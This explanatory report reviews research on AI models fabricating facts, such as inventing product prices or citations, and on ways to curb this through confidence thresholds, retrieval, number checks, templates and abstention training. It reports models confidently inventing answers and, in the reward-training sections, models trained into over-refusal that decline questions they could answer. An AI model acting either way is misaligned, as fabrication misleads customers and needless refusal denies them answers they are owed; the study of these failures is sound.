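Calibration is easy to fix when the shop has test questions with known answers. Software could replace the three average confidences with 80%, 57% and 37%, which would reduce the ECE to zero. But the same 400 answers would still have the highest score, and 80 of them would be wrong, so the AUC would stay at 0.70.

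Real experiments show much the same thing. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made placements based on an image. Its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.44 to 0.16, while the AUC went from 0.64 to 0.62. If a paper reports only a lower calibration error, its method may therefore do little to help a shop catch invented prices.

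### Results from earlier models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, which is discouraging for a shop that needs its model to answer "not listed".

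"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also describes a test in which a model was shown its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" was used as a score. This score separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and better when the model first saw several of its other attempts. In another experiment, a model was trained to predict the probability that it knew the answer to a question. That probability rose when the context contained relevant source material. A shop would want its assistant's confidence about a price to rise in the same way when the product page shows it.

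Models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature mostly fixed this on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also showed that calibration got worse after post-training. Some kinds of post-training seem to harm calibration more than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three related 7-billion-parameter models. The base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another.

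#### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of questions designed partly to test whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, which excludes most current prices. One person wrote the question and its answer, and a second person answered it independently. The OpenAI researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and at least one of four answers from the company's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

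Answers count as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined only 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35.0%, so it was right more often when it did answer (44.5%, against 38.0% for GPT-4o).

"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" tested two kinds of confidence score on four OpenAI models. The first was the confidence each model stated. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but every model overstated its chances of being right. The second was how often a model gave its most common answer when asked the same question 100 times. For o1-preview, the best calibrated of the four, this frequency roughly matched accuracy, so an answer it gave 60 times out of 100 would be right about 60% of the time.

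Choosing questions that GPT-4 models got wrong probably made the overconfidence look worse than it would be on everyday questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that they were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Overall, their stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. In the hardest version of one task, which was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34%, but the real chance of being right was under 10%.

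Asking for the price of an unlisted filter is about as hard as a question gets. If the same pattern holds, the model will overstate its confidence most on questions like this, when the shop most needs a low score.

### Results from newer models

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on 52 diagnostic cases, using the probability each model gave its chosen answer as its confidence score. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick unsolved geometry conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. The table compares their results with those for GPT-4.1.

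| Model and task | Type of score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medical cases | Probability of chosen answer | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medical cases | Probability of chosen answer | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1, image task | Token probability | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1, image task | Confidence elicited from the model | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | Stated chance of success | 0.51 | 0.71 |

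GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predicted an average success rate of 62% but settled only nine of the 87 valid conjectures, or 10%. Its calibration was terrible, but its ranking was still useful, since it settled four of the 17 conjectures (24%) to which it gave at least a 75% chance and five of the other 70 (7%). Forecasting success on research mathematics is very different from recalling a price. The medical results are much better, but with only 52 cases, the AUC for GPT-6 Sol could plausibly be from 0.75 to 0.96.

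*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) used a much larger set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions and measured only how well stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The AUC ranged from 0.50 for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 0.65. Confidence scores can also be useless in one subject even when the overall AUC is good. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.89 on applied and professional questions but 0.49 on natural science, though its run was incomplete.

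Cacioli's first version contained an error that a shop could easily repeat. When his software couldn't find a confidence figure in a reply, it filled in 50. This happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers, and the model's AUC appeared to be 0.53. Without the filled-in figures, it was 0.80.

#### Questions nobody could answer from memory

Some of ConfidenceBench's 200 private questions have answers a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. The 15 models tended to state about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, but the high-performing models answered more than 25% of them correctly.

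This is encouraging because it shows that current models can state low confidence when they lack a fact. But a question about a kiosk on one particular day is obviously obscure, whereas "What does the replacement filter cost?" sounds routine. The four options also give the model a natural figure for a pure guess, 25%, that it wouldn't have when answering a customer's question.

The benchmark's main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, did worst, at 0.367.

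### Withholding answers below a threshold

To turn a score into a control, the shop chooses a threshold and withholds every answer below it. The share of questions that still get an answer is called coverage. For the invented assistant with 1,000 answers, the results would be as follows:

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Error rate | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
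| None | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 0 |
| 70% | 700 | 210 | 30% | 110 |
| 90% | 400 | 80 | 20% | 280 |

With a confidence threshold of 90%, one in five released answers is wrong, although the scores taken literally imply at most one in ten. The threshold halves the error rate, but it leaves 60% of the questions unanswered and withholds nearly half of the correct answers. An error rate therefore means little without the share of questions answered.

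Yona and colleagues report that confidence scores for factual questions usually have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and measured how many correct answers it had to withhold to reduce its error rate to 5%. It had to withhold 52% of them with an AUC of 0.71 and about 28% with an AUC of 0.85. The share withheld fell below 5% only with an AUC of at least 0.95, which is higher than any they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

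A threshold helps even less if nearly all the scores are similar. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers confidence scores between 90% and 100%. Its average confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. A 90% threshold would have let through almost every answer, including most of the errors. The scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 covered more of the scale.

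The choice of score can matter more than the choice of threshold. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two confidence scores for a small Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The first was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the second came from asking the model to verify its own answer. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the first score and 46.3% using the second.

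That advantage didn't carry over fully to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. With 80% of questions answered, self-verification reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while the summed log-probability reduced it to 37.5%. A shop would have to compare the confidence scores on its own customers' questions.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A confidence threshold may work on 100 test questions by luck. Conformal prediction and related methods account for this when they set a threshold using test questions with known answers. They guarantee a limit on errors for new questions without assuming anything about how the model works.

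One way to do this is to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate for a candidate threshold and accept the threshold only if that limit is below the target. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) uses a standard formula for such limits, the Clopper–Pearson bound, and checks over many random splits of its data how often the promise fails. If a threshold releases $n$ test answers and none is wrong, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

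$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The shop would need 59 released answers without an error to claim an error rate below 5%, and 299 to claim one below 1%. If it tries several thresholds on the same questions, it needs a stricter limit, because one threshold could pass by luck.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) applies a related method to SimpleQA but makes answers less specific instead of withholding them. In the filter, this approach could turn "£24" into "between £20 and £30", which would still be invented. The researchers set their thresholds on a random half of SimpleQA and tested them on the other half, with the same mix of answer types in each.

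That split satisfies the main assumption behind these guarantees, which is that the test questions and the new ones come from the same mix. In a shop, that assumption can easily fail, and the old threshold then has no guarantee. This can happen, for example, if staff write test questions that are tidier than customers' questions, the provider updates the model, or the shop adds fifty products whose prices it hasn't published yet.

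The guarantee also applies only to the average over all questions, not to each kind. At temperature zero, the filter assistant gave all 950 listed prices correctly and invented the 50 unlisted ones, so it would meet a 5% limit on errors despite a fabrication rate of 100% on unlisted prices.

To limit fabrication itself, the shop has to choose the threshold using questions about unlisted products, where every price the assistant gives is invented. It could choose one that withholds, say, 95% of those prices, then apply it to listed products and count how many correct prices are also withheld.

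## Experiments that supply or check facts outside the model

A confidence threshold can hold back an invented price, but the real price has to come from the shop's records. The shop can choose how much freedom the model has in reporting it. The model has the most freedom when the shop puts documents in the prompt and lets it answer in its own words. A live lookup narrows the source to one record. A number check still lets the model write the reply but blocks any figure that matches no record. With a template, software inserts the price, so the model never writes it.

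### Documents and web search

In retrieval, software searches the shop's pages for text related to the customer's question and adds the best matches to the context. Suppose the customer owns an FX-20 filter. If the software finds the FX-20 page, the assistant will usually quote the price shown there, but it can still invent one if the page doesn't show a price. In Roig's experiment, the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the questions its documents didn't answer.

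The software may also return the page for the similar FX-20S, which costs £31. The assistant then quotes a real price for the wrong filter. Telling it not to invent prices wouldn't prevent this, because it didn't invent the price.

HALLUHARD, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, shows how much web search helps on hard questions. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and a second model then asks two follow-up questions. In the first three subjects, a judging system extracts individual claims from the answers, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source is missing, is wrongly described or doesn't support the claim. In programming, the whole reply counts as a hallucination if it uses a package or function that doesn't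 exist.

The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of replies for programming.

| Questions | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

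Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus with programming, where the small increases could be due to chance. These figures aren't fabrication rates, because the questions have answers and a true claim counts against the model if the cited source doesn't support it. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

For the questions about research papers, the researchers also reported the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail in both ways.

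| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about 80% of the bad references, but only 30% of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims and 65% of Opus's. One claim in the benchmark, that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, was wrong even though it cited the correct paper.

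Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model can therefore find the right title and still have to guess what the paper says. Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, which may explain why search helped it more. The judging system agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. That is reliable enough to establish that unsupported claims are much more common than bad references.

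A shop shouldn't take a link to a real product page as evidence that the price is on it, as BeSeenByAI's study also showed.

HALLUHARD also gives better evidence about long conversations than the unverified story of the 80% discount. On the tasks that required citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first answer appeared again later. In programming, hallucinations became less common, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower. The conversations had only three turns, but the repeated references suggest that a shop should fetch the price again for each reply, so that the assistant doesn't rely on what it wrote earlier.

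Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on a test of facts from memory and 73.2% on a test with web search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two tests measure different tasks, so the differences don't measure how much search improved either model. Even with search, Gemini 3 Pro, the higher scorer, fell about 16 points short of a perfect score.

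### Looking up a single record

With a live lookup, the model sends a product code to a program, which returns one record from the shop's database or a message that none exists. This should be easier for the model to handle than a long page with no price on it, because the reply makes the missing price explicit. The model still determines whether the lookup is used, which product is looked up and what is written afterwards.

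*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes what such a record could contain, using the example of a growth figure stored with its country, year, value and unit. Solatorio warns that a model can retrieve the right figure and then write a different one. In a study he cites, researchers gave a model an altered drug dosage, and the model sometimes "corrected" it to another value. A model might similarly "correct" a clearance price of £2.40 for a filter that normally costs £24.

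A lookup can also return a stale record. If the shop raises the FX-20 from £24 to £26 in the morning but doesn't update the assistant's database until night, the assistant will quote £24 all day. A better model wouldn't fix this, and neither would checking the reply against the same database. The shop could avoid it by having the assistant read the price from the system that charges the customer.

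### Checking the numbers in a reply

Solatorio's protocol is meant to catch figures that change between the record and the reply. The model has to attach a record's identifier to each number it writes, and a separate program marks the number as verified if it matches that record. The shop sets the matching rule, which could require exact equality or allow rounding. A rule that allows rounding to whole numbers would verify "6%" for a growth rate of 5.7%, so a shop would want exact equality for prices.

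Solatorio proves that an invented number can't get the mark. This follows almost directly from the design, since the program gives the mark only after it finds a match. He reports no experiment. By default, a number without an identifier still appears, but without the mark. A customer may not notice that the mark is missing, so a shop would be safer blocking unverified prices.

The check can also pass a sentence that pairs a true number with the wrong item. If the assistant writes "The copper version costs £24" and attaches the record for the plastic filter, which does cost £24, the sentence passes because the program compares only the numbers.

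#### A number check in a hospital system

Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, built a similar check and ran it on real output. His system estimates the risk that a heart patient in intensive care will deteriorate, and Claude writes a three-sentence alert for the doctor. A program extracts the numbers from the alert and looks for each one among the values in the prompt. If it can trace fewer than 90% of them, the software replaces the alert with a fixed template. An alert with one invented number can therefore still pass, but only if it contains at least ten numbers.

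Boulanger generated 180 alerts from the records of past patients. The number check and a second check on the form of the alert accepted 173 and rejected seven, and all seven rejections were mistakes. Three alerts correctly gave the risk period as the next 12 hours, but 12 was not on the program's list of supplied values. The other four contained the phrase "white blood cell count", and the second check treated "white" as a description of the patient's race. An earlier version of the number check had rejected correct text for quoting the alert threshold and for repeating digits from the patient's case reference.

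He has fixed these faults, but the checks have not yet correctly rejected a real alert, so their detection rate is unknown. Claude may have invented few or no numbers because the summaries were so short. If the check would have caught every invented number, finding none in 180 alerts would put the share of alerts containing one below about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. Doctors haven't reviewed the alerts, so the rate of other errors is unknown.

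Boulanger writes that the check "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation", as his own system shows. The prompt listed the five factors with the largest effect on the risk score under the heading "Top physiological drivers". In 42% of the alerts, the factor with the largest effect was administrative, most often the time since admission, and in another 23% it was a missing measurement. The software also described every changed measurement as "rising", even those that had fallen. An alert that repeated these mistakes would still pass the check if its numbers were correct.

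A shop's number check would have the same weakness. It would pass "£24 including delivery" even if delivery costs extra, and it could not assess "half the price of the premium filter" because that phrase contains no figure. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tries to detect claims of this kind in financial text by matching words and phrases, and warns that its counts are lower bounds.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind HALLUHARD, found similar errors in summaries of clinical trials. One summary reported a decrease as an increase but reused numbers from the source. FActScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into separate facts and checks each against the source, gave that summary a perfect score. It gave zero to another summary that correctly reported an increase from 2.77 to 5.76.

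They also had the model check its own draft in a second call. People read 120 summaries per method. Of the summaries that stated a clear direction, 12.0% reversed the result without the extra check and 10.1% with it, a difference of only three summaries. On a separate task with brain-scan results, the check raised the typical time per report from 112 to 295 seconds, and the rewriting added new content that made the reports less consistent from run to run.

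#### Prompt rules combined with software checks

Indukuri and Agrawal tested a larger set of safeguards in their July 2026 experiment on rewriting résumés. A model that adapts a résumé to a job advert may add skills the candidate never had. In one test, a model described a job that used Amazon's cloud services as if it had used Microsoft's.

The system has five layers. It gives the model a timeline of when technologies came out, so that the model doesn't list a 2022 product under a 2019 job. It reverts any section that mentions a new cloud provider, and rejects versions that lose too many bullet points. The prompt forbids changes to facts such as degrees and company names, and a second model reviews the result.

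Indukuri and Agrawal report that their full system removed between 95% and 99% of errors. But the program that reverts new cloud providers also counts them, so, as they note, the count for that category falls to zero by construction whenever that layer is on. The table, calculated from their counts for 25 résumés at temperature zero, shows the results with and without this category.

| Model | All errors, no safeguards | All errors, full system | Other errors, no safeguards | Other errors, full system |
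|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 62 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 134 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 111 | 3 | 23 | 3 |

Without the cloud category, the reductions are still large, at 57%, 96% and 87%, but they are based on small counts. Two of the three errors left for GPT-4.1-nano were probably false alarms about reworded job titles.

With the prompt rules alone, GPT-4.1-nano's detected errors fell from 62 to zero. The layer that reverts new cloud providers was off in this run, so the zero was not a result of its corrections. However, the researchers tested the rules alone on only one model at one temperature, and with 25 résumés, the true share containing a detectable error could still be as high as 11%.

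The experiment also provides little evidence about invented numbers, because its detector for invented content checked only company names and job titles. The detector would have missed a model adding "Reduced API latency by 90%" to a résumé that gave no such figure, which is the closest equivalent to an invented price.

### Letting software write the price

With a template, the model's reply contains a marker where the price belongs, and software replaces the marker with the price from the record, so the assistant can't invent £24. If the record has no price, the software must replace the whole sentence with "The price is not listed", or the customer will get a sentence with the price missing.

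How much this helps depends on whether the model or software chooses the record. *Provenance Before Prose* compares two designs. In the first, the model picks the findings and numbers, and software puts them into fixed sentences. In the second, called claim-locked reporting, software sets each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength, and the model then writes only the connecting text.

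| Method, clinical trials | Harmful invented results | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | about 5.9% | 12.0% |
| Model fills a template | about 2.5% | 14.3% |
| Software fixes the claims | none found | 0% |

The template more than halved the invented results but didn't reduce reversals, since the software printed whatever the model had chosen. The zero in the last row is partly due to the test's design, which gave the software the correct direction from the dataset. The test therefore shows only that the direction didn't change during writing. On the brain-scan task, fixing the claims also used about 40% less input text than free writing and took 77 seconds instead of 112.

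In the shop, the first design lets the model choose the product code, so it can still look up the FX-20S and show the customer £31. In the second, the software could take the code from the page the customer is viewing, or have the customer pick the filter from a list. Either would prevent most wrong matches, but the record could still be out of date. The model could also write "for a pack of two" after the price of a single filter. The software can prevent this by inserting the product name, quantity and delivery terms along with the price.

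The fixed text also needs testing. Boulanger's fallback template picked the factors with the largest effect on the risk score, whether they raised or lowered it. In one example, it attributed a patient's high risk to a blood pressure trend that had lowered the score, and the number check did not catch the error. A mistake in a template affects every reply that uses it, but it is easy to reproduce and fix.

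A template works for a question about one price, but it is inflexible because nobody can write fixed sentences for every question about hard water.

### Forms that force an answer

To fill a template, the model usually returns its choices as JSON. Constrained decoding can guarantee that each field has the right form, or that a product code is on the shop's list, but not that the code is the right one. If a customer asks about a copper version that isn't on the list, a model without a "none of these" option has to pick a wrong code.

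*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much such a form can change a model's behaviour. It showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a form whose fields allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in a form that required an answer in every field. Any specific answer was invented, so the percentages below are fabrication rates.

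| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction when answering in prose, but always invented one when the form required it. Haiku and Opus rarely invented one on the strict form because they mostly refused to fill it in. Haiku wrote an explanation instead in all 40 trials, which is honest, but software that expects JSON would treat it as an error.

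Usman told the models not to infer people's feelings and to say so when there was no data. This instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4% when the models answered in prose. With the strict form, it made no difference for four of the six models he tested, including GPT-5.5, which still invented a reaction every time. It worked completely for one small model, Phi-4, which left every field empty. He ran only ten trials per model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 39% to 4% in one format and no change in another. A shop that tests "do not invent prices" in a chat window and then moves the assistant to a form could lose the instruction's benefit without noticing.

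The type of field also matters. In a second test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that had no transcript. In all 20 trials, it chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field. A price field that accepts only numbers is like the list of moods, because neither lets the model report that the information is missing.

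Giving a model a way to decline to answer takes little work, and it was enough for GPT-5.5, but it did little for most of the open-weight models. Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding and included "insufficient evidence" among the permitted values. In about 200 trials, they never output it for the main question of how people felt. Usman's preprint is about moods rather than prices, so a shop would have to test its own form and model.

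Some developers give the model a way to record that a fact is missing. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) extracts facts from hospital discharge notes using a prompt that includes "Do not invent information" and offers "not_documented" as a value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instead tells the model to enter the first value on the list when a required field has a fixed list of values, no default and no answer in the image. That keeps the output valid, but if the list for a shop's availability field began with "in stock", every product with unknown availability would appear to be in stock.

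If a form lets the model leave fields empty, the model may also leave too many empty. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data into forms, therefore counts wrongly omitted values separately from invented ones.

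## Experiments that train models to decline

Forms, lookups and thresholds all compensate for a model's tendency to answer. Whoever trains the model can change that tendency, which also changes the effect of telling it not to invent facts.

In the filter example, "not listed" started with a score of 1.5. The instruction "do not invent prices" added 0.8, which reduced fabrication from 85% to 72%. Suppose extra training raised the starting score to 4.5 whenever the price is missing. The assistant would then invent a price 22% of the time without the instruction and 11% with it. The instruction would therefore prevent half of the inventions, compared with about 15% before the training.

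### A reward for declining

Developers can train a model to decline with reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model writes several replies to each training question, and software scores them. Training then makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

A simple scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the exam-style scoring described earlier with a threshold of 50%, so the model scores higher on average by declining whenever its chance of being right is below that.

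A model can also do fairly well under this scheme by declining far too often. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 20 of 100 training questions and a 20% chance on the other 80.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 34 | 66 | 0 | −32 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Declines only the 80 doubtful questions | 18 | 2 | 80 | +16 |

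A model can gain 32 of the 48 available points by declining every question, without telling easy questions from hard ones. Rewarding abstention makes the problem worse. If declining earned half a point, answering every question would score −32, declining every question +50, and declining only the hard ones +56, so declining every question would gain 82 of the 88 available points.

### Two OpenAI models and three error rates

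Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA in the company's 2025 announcement of their work. The *Nature* paper's figures for these models differ somewhat but show the same pattern.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives two more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones. A ranking by accuracy counts only right answers, so it places o4-mini higher. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini −51. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored higher by declining every question, because only 46% of the answers it gave were right.

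OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement what it changed between the two models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from training to abstain.

The same results also produce three different "hallucination rates", depending on which questions count:

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 33% | 99% |
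| Questions the model answered | 54% | 76% |

OpenAI's announcement reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. Some other published rates count only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. That comes closest to a fabrication rate, since it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. But it can make a very accurate model look terrible, because a model that gets 95% of questions right and the other 5% wrong has a rate of 100%. Wrong answers as a share of answers given is the most useful rate to a customer who has just received an answer. A shop that compares two vendors' rates has to check that both use the same definition.

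### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SimpleQA, tested the +1, 0, −1 reward on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained versions with a two-outcome reward, which gave −1 both for a wrong answer and for declining.

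Suppose the model writes two replies to a question it can't answer, one declining and the other inventing an answer. Under the two-outcome reward both get −1, so training favors neither. Under the three-outcome reward the refusal gets 0 and the invention −1, so the refusal becomes more likely. If one reply declines and the other is right, the refusal's reward is below the average and it becomes less likely.

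The table shows averages over the four question sets, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Wrong, untrained | Wrong, two-outcome reward | Wrong, TruthRL | Right, untrained | Right, two-outcome reward | Right, TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 53.1 | 63.3 | 20.5 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama, with documents | 54.1 | 47.7 | 18.8 | 37.7 | 52.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen, no documents | 61.4 | 70.6 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
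| Qwen, with documents | 46.5 | 50.1 | 14.6 | 38.6 | 47.9 | 37.6 |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by between 61% and 79% compared with the untrained models, and changed the number of right answers only modestly. Models trained with the two-outcome reward are the fairer comparison, because they had the same kind of training without the incentive to decline. Compared with those models, TruthRL produced between 6 and 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions. It avoided six to eight wrong answers for each right answer lost when the models had no documents, but only three or four when they did, because a model with documents has more right answers to lose.

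The effect carried over to the three question sets outside the training data. On HotpotQA, Llama's wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9% with documents, and its right answers rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly, to 84.6%.

The result most relevant to the unlisted filter comes from a group of CRAG questions that almost none of the trained or untrained versions could answer. TruthRL declined 84.5% of these and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly, whereas some models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them. An assistant with this error rate would still invent a price for about one in six or seven customers who asked about the filter.

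### Too much refusal

Training can also teach a model to decline questions it could have answered, which researchers call over-refusal. Wei and colleagues tested the half-point bonus for declining on Llama, using CRAG with documents, along with a half-point penalty:

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
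| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The shares of right answers follow from the other two columns. Changing the reward for declining from a penalty to neutral reduced wrong answers by 7.5 per 100 questions and right answers by 1.1. Changing it from neutral to a bonus reduced wrong answers by a further 3.6 and right answers by a further 6.1.

An older method called R-Tuning failed much more badly. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model tries each training question 256 times. If it never gets the right answer, the researchers replace the answer in the training data with "I don't know", then train the model to copy the edited data. On GSM8K, the trained model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before this training. Refusal explains only part of the drop, because training on ordinary answers to the same question set also reduced the score, to 16.3%. The drop still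 shows how far a habit learned on one kind of question can spread to another.

A shop that trains an assistant to copy answers from its price list also risks making it fabricate more. When Llama learned to copy CRAG's correct answers, its average share of wrong answers without documents rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. Wei and colleagues think that training a model on answers it doesn't know encourages it to write things it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on new information reduced hallucination at first but increased it later. A list of 950 questions with 950 prices would contain no example of a missing price, so it could teach the assistant to answer every such question with a number.

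The shop could add questions about unlisted products and give "not listed" the full +1, since that is the right answer to them. Wei and colleagues tried something similar by giving +1 for declining questions they had marked as unknown based on 256 attempts. Llama's wrong answers on CRAG rose slightly, from 19.4% to 21.9%, perhaps because the marks went out of date as the model learned. Whether a product page lists a price doesn't change as the model learns, so the idea might work better for the shop, but it would need to be tested there.

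### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to answer every question and attach an accurate confidence score, which leaves the decision to withhold the answer to someone else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

$$R = c - (s - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.24 if it states 95%.

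A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but Damani and colleagues point out that it can favor deliberately wrong answers. With that penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60% scores about −0.07 on average, while an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0.

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA that came with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, and both in another third. The missing information makes these questions much like asking for a price that a product page doesn't list. The table compares the result with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. The last two columns are averages over six question sets not used in training.

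| | HotpotQA, ordinary | HotpotQA, confidence reward | Other sets, ordinary | Other sets, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

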